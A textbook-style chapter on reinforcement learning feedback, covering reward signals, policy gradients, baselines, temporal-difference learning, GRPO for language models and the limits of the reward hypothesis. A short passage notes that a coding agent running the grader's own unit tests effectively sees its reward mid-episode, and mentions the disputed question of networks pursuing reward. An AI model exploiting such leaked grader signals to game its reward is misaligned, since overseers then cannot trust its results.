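# Reward and error signals for agents that learn by acting

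## What a learner can be told after it acts

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which systems learn to act by trial and error. The system takes an action, the situation changes, and the system receives a number, called a reward, that rates the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that brings higher rewards. In supervised learning, the more familiar branch, a person prepares examples labelled with the correct answer, such as scanned letters with the character each one stands for, and the system learns to reproduce those answers. A system that learns by acting usually has no correct answers to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) single out two features of learning by acting. The system has to discover good actions by trying them, and an action can affect situations and rewards long afterwards.

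Early successes included a program that played backgammon and a controller that balanced a pole on a moving cart. The same framework now covers much larger systems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) starts with small grid worlds and ends with language models that learn from human feedback and from reasoning problems.

After acting, a learner may receive a number, or someone may show it how to do the task, say which of two attempts was better, or correct a single action. Each kind of feedback changes the learner in a different way.

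### A robot that collects cans

A small example from Sutton and Barto illustrates most of the terms. A mobile robot with a rechargeable battery collects empty drink cans in an office. The *agent* is the part of the robot that makes high-level decisions. The *state* is the information the agent uses to decide, here only whether the battery is high or low. The *actions* are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, return to recharge. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action: +1 for every can, and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

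A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. This robot's policy could be as simple as searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters.

An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from start to end, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in it. Suppose the robot works in shifts of five decisions and starts with a high battery. It searches and finds two cans, searches again and finds one while the battery drops to low, recharges, searches and finds two more, then waits and gets nothing. The rewards are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 0. The *return* is their sum, 5. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

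$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the same shift has a return of 2 + 0.9 + 0 + 1.458 + 0, or about 4.36.

If the robot had searched at the third step and run out of battery, the undiscounted return would have been 2. Chance decides whether a low battery lasts through a search, so the return from one shift is weak evidence of how good a policy is. Training aims to raise the expected return, the average over many episodes.

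The *grader* is the program, person or other model that assigns the reward. Sutton and Barto treat the reward computation as outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the robot. They argue that this computation defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

Episodes are also the learner's data, and it matters whose policy produced them. Training is *on-policy* when the data come from the learner's own current attempts and *off-policy* when they come from something else, such as an older version of the policy, a conventional controller or a human expert. Off-policy data can be easy to get, because they may already exist, but they can have gaps. Suppose the office kept a year of records from a robot that always recharged when its battery was low. Such records, however many there are, can't show what would have happened if the robot had searched instead.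 They lack what Sutton and Barto call coverage, which requires the policy that generated the data to take, at least occasionally, every action that the policy under study might take. Sutton and Barto describe off-policy methods as more general than on-policy ones, though often noisier and slower to converge.

### Answers, scores and demonstrations

*Instructive* feedback names the correct action and is the same whatever the learner did. *Evaluative* feedback rates the action the learner took. Sutton and Barto's first edition (1998) gives the example of a learner that has 100 possible actions and picks number 32. Evaluative feedback might be a score of 7.2, while instructive feedback would be that number 67 was correct.

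A score of 7.2 for action 32 is almost useless on its own, because it doesn't show whether the other 99 actions would have scored 3 or 300. The learner can find out only by trying some of them and comparing the scores. It may predict that action 33 is similar to action 32 and would score about the same. Neural networks constantly make predictions of this sort, and many of them are good. But the prediction depends on the learner's assumptions about which actions are alike, since the score contains no information about action 33.

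When there are only two actions and exactly one works, a score can reveal which is correct, because the failure of one means the other is right. This inference breaks down when outcomes depend partly on chance. The first edition describes a learner that treats every success as proof that its action was correct and every failure as proof that the other one was. If one action succeeds 10% of the time and the other 20%, both mostly fail, so the learner keeps switching between them. If the rates are 80% and 90%, both mostly succeed, and the learner can settle on the worse one. In simulations of the two cases, averaged over 2,000 runs, the learner ended up choosing the better action only slightly more than half the time.

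A demonstration is a form of instruction because it pairs each situation with an action, but it covers only the situations the demonstrator encounters. Barto and Dietterich (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, consider a learner that studies recordings of a good driver on a highway. Sooner or later the learner steers slightly wrong and puts its right wheels off the road. It has no example of what to do there, because the driver never made that mistake. A policy that is correct in 99.99% of the driver's situations can still end in a crash. An instructor in the passenger seat could name the right action in situations the learner's own mistakes create, but would have to be there while the learner drives.

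### The learner chooses its own evidence

Barto and Dietterich compare learning from scores to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a good signal. Each reading rates the current spot but does not show which direction leads to a better one. Someone looking up a name in a telephone directory can stop on seeing it, but the walker has to visit worse spots to know which spot is the best in the area.

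In ordinary supervised learning, the examples come from a fixed source and don't depend on the system's output. When a learner acts, each action determines which score it receives and, in most tasks, which situation comes next, so its data change as its policy improves. For example, a walking robot that falls at its second step collects plenty of data about falling but none about the tenth step.

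A learner that sees only the rewards of the actions it takes can get stuck on a worse action, even where there is only one situation. Sutton and Barto generated 2,000 problems, each with ten actions whose rewards varied randomly around fixed averages. A greedy learner, which always took the action with the best average so far, found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first rewards from the best action were low, so it stopped taking that action and never collected the data that would have corrected its estimate. It earned about 1 per step when 1.55 was possible. A learner that acted at random one time in ten usually found the best action, but it continued to take worse ones on some steps.

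### A lock with twenty choices

As an example, suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices in a row, each left or right. Only one of the $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible codes works. The lock always starts in the same position, and the code never changes. Each attempt is an episode with a horizon of 20.

Someone who knows the code opens the lock once while the learner watches. The learner copies the 20 choices and opens the lock on its first attempt. One demonstration is enough because exact copying keeps the learner in situations it has already seen, so it avoids the driver's problem. If the learner had a 1% chance of getting each choice wrong, it would open the lock about 82% of the time, and the demonstration would not show how to recover from a mistake.

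Now suppose there is no demonstration, but a teacher lets the learner make any 20 choices and then marks each one right or wrong. The learner reverses the wrong choices, about ten of them, and opens the lock on its second attempt. The marks are evaluative, but with two options per choice, every "wrong" also reveals the right option. With ten options per choice, a "wrong" would leave nine possibilities, but the learner would still need at most ten attempts, because a mark at every step lets it search all 20 places at once. *Dense feedback* is a signal at every step, or nearly every step.

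Without the teacher, the only feedback is whether the lock opens. This is a *sparse reward*, which is zero almost everywhere and positive only for success at the end. A random attempt gets all 20 choices right with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, so independent random attempts take 1,048,576 tries on average. At ten seconds each, that many tries would take about four months without a break, with a 37% chance that the lock would still be shut afterward. A learner that recorded failed codes and never repeated them would halve the average to roughly 524,000 tries, but adding one more choice to the code would double it again. If the lock sometimes stuck on the correct code, the learner could not safely rule out any code it had tried.

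The learner needs so many attempts because "not open" eliminates only one code out of a million. The result is the same whether a code has one mistake or 20, so the learner cannot recognise a near miss. It also cannot tell which of its choices caused the failure, a difficulty researchers call *credit assignment*. A lock that displayed the number of correct choices would also give just one score per attempt, but the learner could change one choice at a time, see whether the number rose or fell, and open the lock by the 21st attempt at the latest.

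The figure of a million also depends on the learner noticing nothing during an attempt. Suppose the lock jams audibly at the first wrong choice. Each failed attempt then settles one more place in the code, and the learner needs 11 attempts on average and 21 at most, although the reward is as sparse as before. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if the learner can recognise a state it has visited before and try a new action there, standard methods solve the classic combination lock in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with its length. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves a guarantee of this kind for tasks with a limited number of recognisable states.

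Locks of this sort are a standard hard case in the theory. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on finding the shapes that molecules can take, uses one as a test problem and reports that random exploration takes on the order of $2^T$ attempts for a lock of $T$ steps. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds a harder version, the "diabolical combination lock". With ten actions at each step, random choices earn the top reward with probability $10^{-100}$. The lock also gives a small reward, 0.1 half of the time, when the learner leaves the correct path. Collecting this reward rules out the large one for the rest of the episode, so a learner that pursues the reward it can easily reach learns to leave the correct path.

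Nobody had to define success for the 20-choice lock, because the bolt moves only for the right code. A robot that should tidy a room has no such built-in test, so someone must write its signal, which raises the questions of who does so and what happens if they write it badly. The learner in the lock example could also keep a list of codes to avoid. A neural network has parameters instead of a list, so there must be a way to work out from "not open" which parameters to change, in which direction and by how much. Finally, the feedback alone determined whether the learner needed two attempts or a million to open the same lock with the same code. This raises the question of how much information a given signal gives a learner, and whether that amount can be measured.

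## How a reward becomes a change in the policy

To train a neural network on rewards, a program has to turn each reward into a change in the network's parameters. The dominant method for language models, also common elsewhere, uses the *policy gradient*, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the expected return changes as that parameter increases. If the program moves every parameter a small step in the direction of its entry, the expected return goes up.

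### From a return to a direction

The return depends on things in the world, such as a bolt that moves or a can in an office, and usually has no formula that a program could differentiate. But the policy is a network, so a program can calculate how its probabilities change with its parameters. The derivation only requires differentiating those probabilities, not the return.

Write $\tau$ for an episode, $R(\tau)$ for its return and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces it. The expected return is

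$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

Changing $\theta$ does not change the return of any particular episode, only how often that episode happens. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, \frac{\nabla p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)}\, R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $p_\theta(\tau)$, which turns a sum over every possible episode into an average over the episodes the policy produces. There are too many possible episodes to list, but a program can estimate the average by running the policy repeatedly.

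The probability of an episode is a product: the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the world's probability for each response. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in it depend on $\theta$. The rest have a gradient of zero, which leaves

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action taken at step $t$. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, this means that nobody has to differentiate through the environment. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so practitioners usually replace $R(\tau)$ with $G_t$, the return from step $t$ onwards. Ronald Williams published the resulting method, REINFORCE, in 1992. It runs an episode, computes the returns and then updates the parameters:

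$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the return scales the step in that direction. The designer chooses the step size $\alpha$, a small positive number. Because $\nabla \log \pi$ equals $\nabla \pi / \pi$, an action with a low probability gets a larger update when it occurs, which compensates for how rarely it occurs.

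For the 20-choice lock, the return is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. A failed attempt doesn't change the policy, because the update multiplies every direction by the return, which is zero. After the first success, the update raises the probability of all 20 choices together.

### Measuring a return against an expectation

An estimate of the policy gradient from a single attempt is right on average but can be very inaccurate. Suppose a policy chooses once between left, for a reward of 10, and right, for a reward of 11. Its single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of going right, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is currently one half. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left, so an attempt that goes right gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5, or +5.5, and one that goes left gives 10 × −0.5, or −5.

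The average update is +0.25, which correctly favours right, the better action. But the update from each attempt differs from that average by 5.25. Since both rewards are positive, every attempt makes the chosen action more likely, even when it is the worse one. The program would have to average about 440 attempts to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient.

If we subtract the average reward, 10.5, before multiplying, going right contributes 0.5 × 0.5 and going left contributes −0.5 × −0.5. Both equal +0.25, so a single attempt gives the exact answer.

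The number subtracted is a *baseline*, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged for any policy. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the short proof. For a baseline $b$, the expected value of the subtracted term is

$$\mathbb{E}[b\, \nabla \log \pi] = b \sum_a \pi(a)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

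The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. $b$ must be the same for every action, because otherwise it could not move outside the sum. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the same condition, that a baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. In the example, subtracting 11 from the reward for right and 10 from the reward for left would make every update zero and erase the difference the policy needs to learn.

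Subtracting a poorly chosen baseline, such as 1,000, from both rewards would make the estimates far noisier. The average reward is a sensible baseline but not always the best one, and *The Optimal Reward Baseline* describes earlier experiments in which a different baseline outperformed it. In the example, once the policy picks right 90% of the time, the average reward is 10.9, but only a baseline of 10.1 removes the noise completely.

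In tasks with many states, the usual baseline is the *value* of the state, $V(s)$, which is the policy's expected return from that state. The difference $G_t - V(s_t)$ estimates the *advantage*, or how much better things turned out than expected. Suppose the can-collecting robot's shifts have an average return of 4, and the shift in which its battery ran flat had a return of 2. Without a baseline, the update would make the actions in that shift more likely, because the return is positive. Subtracting the baseline gives an advantage of −2, so the update makes those actions less likely.

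### Learning from the next prediction

The value of a state is itself something the learner has to estimate. A *Monte Carlo* method waits until the episode ends and then moves each prediction part of the way towards the return that followed. A *temporal-difference* (TD) method updates after every step, by comparing its prediction for the state it has just left with the reward it received plus its prediction for the new state, $s'$:

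$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

This is the *TD error*. The method then adds $\alpha\delta$ to $V(s)$.

Suppose a delivery robot always passes through a corridor, a lift and a doorway, in that order, and earns a reward of 1 on leaving the doorway. The predictions for all three places start at 0, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5. On the first run, the TD errors in the corridor and the lift are both 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0, or 0. The error at the doorway is 1 + 0 − 0, or 1, so the doorway's prediction rises to 0.5. On the second run, the error in the lift is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0, or 0.45, so the lift's prediction rises to 0.225. The error at the doorway is 1 + 0 − 0.5, or 0.5, which raises its prediction to 0.75.

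| | Corridor | Lift | Doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD, after one run | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TD, after two runs | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Monte Carlo, after one run | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Monte Carlo, after two runs | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The prediction for leaving the lift rose because the doorway's prediction had risen, even though that step never earned a reward. The corridor's prediction won't rise until the third run. Monte Carlo is faster here because every run ends the same way, so the outcome contains no noise.

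Outcomes in most tasks are noisy, and TD learning can then do better than Monte Carlo learning. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, describes a board-game position that a player has learned from long experience leads to a loss 90% of the time. In one game, the player reaches a new position, moves from it into the bad one, and wins anyway. A Monte Carlo learner pairs the new position with the win and rates it highly. A TD learner pairs it with the bad position and rates it poorly, which is the better conclusion because the win was luck.

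Sutton tested the idea on random walks along a row of five positions. Each walk started in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it left the row, and the task was to predict, from each position, the chance of leaving on the right. A setting called $\lambda$ determined how far back each TD error spread. At $\lambda = 1$ the method gave the same results as waiting for the outcome, while at $\lambda = 0$ it changed only the latest prediction. Sutton used 100 training sets of ten walks each. After repeated passes over the same set until the predictions settled, $\lambda = 0$ was the most accurate and $\lambda = 1$ the least. After a single pass, $\lambda = 1$ was still the least accurate, but the best setting was around 0.3 rather than 0, because $\lambda = 0$ moves information back only one step per pass.

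Part of the advantage of temporal-difference (TD) learning over Monte Carlo estimation comes from pooling data across episodes that pass through different states. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) analyses a task in which the first action leads to one of $k$ states, all of which lead to a shared state with a noisy reward. With ten such states and 100 episodes, a Monte Carlo estimate for each state uses about ten episodes. A TD estimate uses all 100 because it includes the value of the shared state, and this reduces its variance by a factor of ten.

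TD learning introduces bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a TD target varies little because it contains only one random reward and one random transition, but it also contains the learner's own estimate, which may be wrong. If $V(s')$ is too high, the error passes to $V(s)$. Sutton describes a case that would mislead a TD learner, in which a new position leads to a bad one that usually loses but always wins when reached from the new position. A Monte Carlo learner would learn about these wins from the final outcomes, while a TD learner would keep lowering its estimate of the new position.

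Monte Carlo and TD methods assign prediction errors differently. In an example from *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, a driver leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects to need another 10. The drive from the highway takes 23 minutes, so the Monte Carlo error for the prediction at the highway exit is 8 minutes, which the driver can compute only at home. The TD error for that prediction is 10 + 10 − 15, or 5 minutes, and the driver can compute it while behind the truck. TD assigns the other 3 minutes to the prediction made behind the truck. Without discounting, the TD errors from any point to the end add up to the Monte Carlo error at that point, if the estimate for each state doesn't change along the way.

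If $V$ is accurate, the average TD error after an action equals that action's advantage. *Actor-critic* methods use this fact to train two networks, an actor and a critic. The critic learns $V$, and its TD errors replace the return in the policy gradient that trains the actor. The policy can then start to change before an episode ends.

Animals may learn from a similar signal. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea to a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, which proposed that neurons releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, broadcast a TD error. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques fired more at an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected one failed to arrive, and did not react to one that was fully predicted. Later experiments supported a causal role. When researchers stimulated these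 neurons with light, rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. However, many dopamine neurons don't show the pattern, and in 2013 researchers found that dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The original theory did not predict this, though a modified version can accommodate it. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, so the total training time they needed stayed the same across a 20-fold range in the number of rewards. Standard TD models do not explain this, and the paper favours a theory in which the brain works backwards from a reward to the cues that came before it. Some work, including *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, still supports TD learning as a description of the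 brain, but whether dopamine signals a TD error in general is now an open question.

### Scoring answers in groups

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is the whole response. The reward is usually zero until the last token, when a grader checks the answer or rates the text.

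For several years the standard method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that estimates an advantage for every token. PPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy produced the batch, and the token stops contributing to the update once this ratio has moved too far in the intended direction. With a limit of 20%, a token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.10 stops contributing once its probability rises above 0.12.

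PPO's critic is typically a second network about as large as the policy. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

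Every token in the attempt receives this same number. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on each update, and the original version of GRPO also penalizes the policy for moving too far from a reference model.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token in a successful attempt gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and every token in a failed attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58.

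| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero, so the rewards produce no update. This is a serious obstacle on hard tasks, where all eight may fail. Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on how a program computes the standard deviation. The figures here follow the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of attempts. Dividing by seven instead would give +1.62 and −0.54.

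*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division. The drawback, according to the textbook, is that a lone success among many failures then counts for less, though it may be the most useful attempt in the batch. GRPO's original formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so each token in a failed answer of 1,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a failed answer of 100.

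*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

Yang and colleagues attribute the popularity of methods without a critic for language models to the large amount of memory a critic takes up and the ease of restarting from the same prompt as often as necessary. A robot, by contrast, cannot easily return to the same state 64 times.

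### Credit for single tokens

A score at the end of an episode applies to everything that led to it, so GRPO relies on differences between attempts to assign credit. If all eight answers in the group with two successes have the same length and open with the same sentence, that sentence's tokens receive +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times. These add up to zero, so the update neither favours nor discourages the sentence. If both successes and one failure then set up the correct equation, while the other five failures set up a wrong one, the correct equation receives a total of +2.89 and the wrong one −2.89. The update therefore favours the correct equation, even though the policy was never told which equation was correct.

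The comparison is much less precise further into the answer. The attempt that set up the correct equation and still failed may have made only one arithmetic error, but every correct line after the equation also gets −0.58. A pointless detour in a successful answer gets +1.73, the same as the step that solved the problem. These mistakes tend to cancel out over many attempts, because harmless detours appear in failures as well. But in a longer answer, more tokens share one score, so it takes more attempts to tell their effects apart. Yang and colleagues conclude that a single advantage for the whole response works well for short answers that a program can check, but becomes limiting as responses grow longer and rewards sparser.

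One remedy is to restart from partway through an answer. VinePPO, a method Yang and colleagues describe, feeds part of an answer back to the model, samples several continuations, and uses their average reward to estimate the value of that point. If six of eight continuations succeed from just before a line, but only two of eight from just after it, the line's estimated advantage is −0.5. This method needs no critic, but it needs many more samples. TEMPO, another method in the survey, needs fewer samples because it arranges the existing attempts in a tree, with a branch wherever two of them diverge, and compares the outcomes on either side of each branch. Yang and colleagues report consistent improvements from methods of this kind. A different approach is to have a teacher model score every token.

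### How a label differs from a score

Supervised learning uses almost the same gradient as policy-gradient methods. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of several training methods as a coefficient multiplied by $\nabla \log \pi$. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1 and the tokens come from examples that people selected. In GRPO, the coefficient depends mainly on the advantage and the tokens come from the policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the policy gradient as supervised learning in which the labels are the learner's own actions, weighted by how well they turned out.

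The difference matters most when the policy is wrong. Suppose it chooses among three options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is correct. The network computes a raw score for each option, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A label marking the third option as correct produces a gradient of −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9 on the three scores. The update therefore raises the correct option's score directly, even though the policy rarely chooses that option.

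The policy has to choose an option before it receives a reward, and it will most likely choose the first. If that option has an advantage of −1, the gradients for the three options' scores are −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. The first option's score falls, but the second option's score rises twice as much as the third's, even though the second option is also wrong. The reward doesn't show which of the other two options is better, so the update favours the one the policy already preferred.

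### What the network receives

A language model produces an answer from the prompt and the tokens so far. The grader then assigns a reward, and a separate program converts the reward into a number called the advantage. The code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* multiplies the log-probability of the response by this advantage. The program then calculates the gradient of the product and uses it to update the model's parameters. In a method with a critic, the reward also helps set the target for the critic's predictions.

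The reward therefore scales the update but is not normally an input to the policy network. If a grader doubled the reward for every answer in a group, GRPO would compute the same advantages and make the same update, so the doubling would not affect the network. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that rewards select parameters and are not given to the model. It compares training to breeding dogs that happen to sit on command, without ever giving a dog a biscuit. Whether a network trained this way can still come to pursue reward is a separate, disputed question.

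Designers can make the reward an input to the policy, as a comment below the essay points out. Some policies take a desired return as input and learn from recorded episodes, each labelled with the return it achieved. A user can then ask for a high return. In some experiments on learning to adapt quickly, the policy's input includes rewards from earlier steps or attempts, so the policy can change its behaviour within a task while its parameters stay fixed.

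An agent can also receive the same information by accident. A program that learns a video game from the screen may see the score there. A coding agent that runs unit tests as it works reads the results as text, and if the grader uses the same tests, the agent has in effect seen its reward before the episode ends.

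## Turning a goal into a reward function

Unlike the 20-choice lock, most tasks have no built-in test of success, so a person has to write the reward. They must express the goal as one number per step, and there is a fairly precise answer to whether every goal can be expressed that way.

### What one number per step can express

In 2004, Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that whatever people mean by a goal or purpose can be treated as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time.

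Nobody can test this claim without first saying what a goal is. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, in order. Because chance affects what happens, the preferences must also cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. Four conditions on such preferences come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

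- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: for someone with the ranking above, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a certain banana.

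If the preferences meet all four conditions, and only then, there is a utility function $u$ such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Rewards follow easily. At each step $t$ after a history $h$, the designer pays the agent the change in utility that the step brought:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant, but each reward may depend on everything that happened before it.

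Most reinforcement learning uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on what is happening now: the current state, the action and perhaps the state that follows. Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward requires a fifth condition. Take any two futures, $A$ and $B$, and put the same step $t$ in front of both. The condition is that

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

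where $\gamma(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step but not on the futures. In other words, what has just happened can shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse which one is better. The factor $\gamma(t)$ is the familiar discount factor, except that it may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable Markov reward exists exactly when the preferences meet all five conditions.

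### One light in two rooms

Some simple goals fail the fifth condition. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, 2021) consider three ways to describe a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of episodes. They prove that each way can describe tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One of their examples has the structure of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

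Suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn and should leave the light on in exactly one of them, no matter which. The designer can choose four rewards: $a$ for leaving the light on in the first room, $b$ for leaving it off there, and $c$ and $d$ for the same choices in the second room.

| First room | Second room | Return | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | $a + d$ | Yes |
| Off | On | $b + c$ | Yes |
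| On | On | $a + c$ | No |
| Off | Off | $b + d$ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $a + b + c + d$, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger, so no choice of numbers works. Discounting multiplies $c$ and $d$ by $\gamma$ in both totals, so they remain equal. The fifth condition fails because the better choice in the second room depends on what the robot did in the first.

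Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is a robot on a grid that should keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the tasks, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm constructs a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise determines that none exists. But it needs a complete description of the environment, and even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

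One solution is to let the reward depend on history. If the state in the second room includes whether the first light is on, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the opposite setting. This takes one extra bit of memory. A reward that could depend on the entire history in an arbitrary way would require far more memory and experience. The possible histories multiply with every step, like the lock's possible codes, and the agent may learn nothing about the reward for one history from experience with another. In practice, the designer therefore has to find a short summary of the past that contains what the goal depends on.

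The restriction to Markov rewards hardly matters for a language model, because its state contains the whole history. A grader that reads the finished answer can therefore reward any property of it.

### Limits, risk and values without a common scale

Memory doesn't help with goals that break one of the first four conditions, because even a history-dependent reward needs those. A common case is a goal with a limit, such as a delivery service that wants as much profit as possible while keeping its average delay to 10 minutes or less. Suppose plan A earns a profit of 1 with an average delay of 10 minutes, and plan B earns 3 with an average delay of 14. The service prefers A because B breaks the limit.

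Suppose that on half of all days, chosen at random, the service has to follow plan C, which earns nothing and has no delays. Mixing A with C gives an average profit of 0.5 and an average delay of 5 minutes, while mixing B with C gives 1.5 and 7 minutes. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the service now prefers the one with B. Independence forbids this reversal, because both plans were mixed with C in the same way. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that goals with limits on an average can violate independence, and another to show that they can violate continuity. A penalty for each late minute can't reproduce the service's goal exactly, because the penalty still applies when the average delay is well below the limit.

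Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. A designer who wants to maximize the average minus three times the variance would prefer the second policy, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first number. With that memory, a reward can single out this policy. But Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives more generally, as economists have known since the 1950s.

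Their main objection is to completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Some people believe that happiness and justice have no common scale, or that a walk on the beach can't be compared with a good breakfast. Someone who was indifferent between the walk and the breakfast would choose the breakfast if it came with slightly better coffee, while someone who couldn't compare them would still have no preference. A utility function can't represent the second person, because if it gives two options the same number, any improvement to one of them settles the choice.

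Bowling and colleagues proved which conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it, but they don't claim that all human goals meet them. The reward hypothesis therefore holds only for goals that do. A designer who writes a reward for a self-driving taxi sets how much safety, punctuality and energy use count against one another, even if nobody has thought about what those trade-offs should be. Alternatives include explicit constraints, several separate rewards and goals written in formal logic. Most designers still use a single number, and usually they struggle because they don't know what number to write.

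### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

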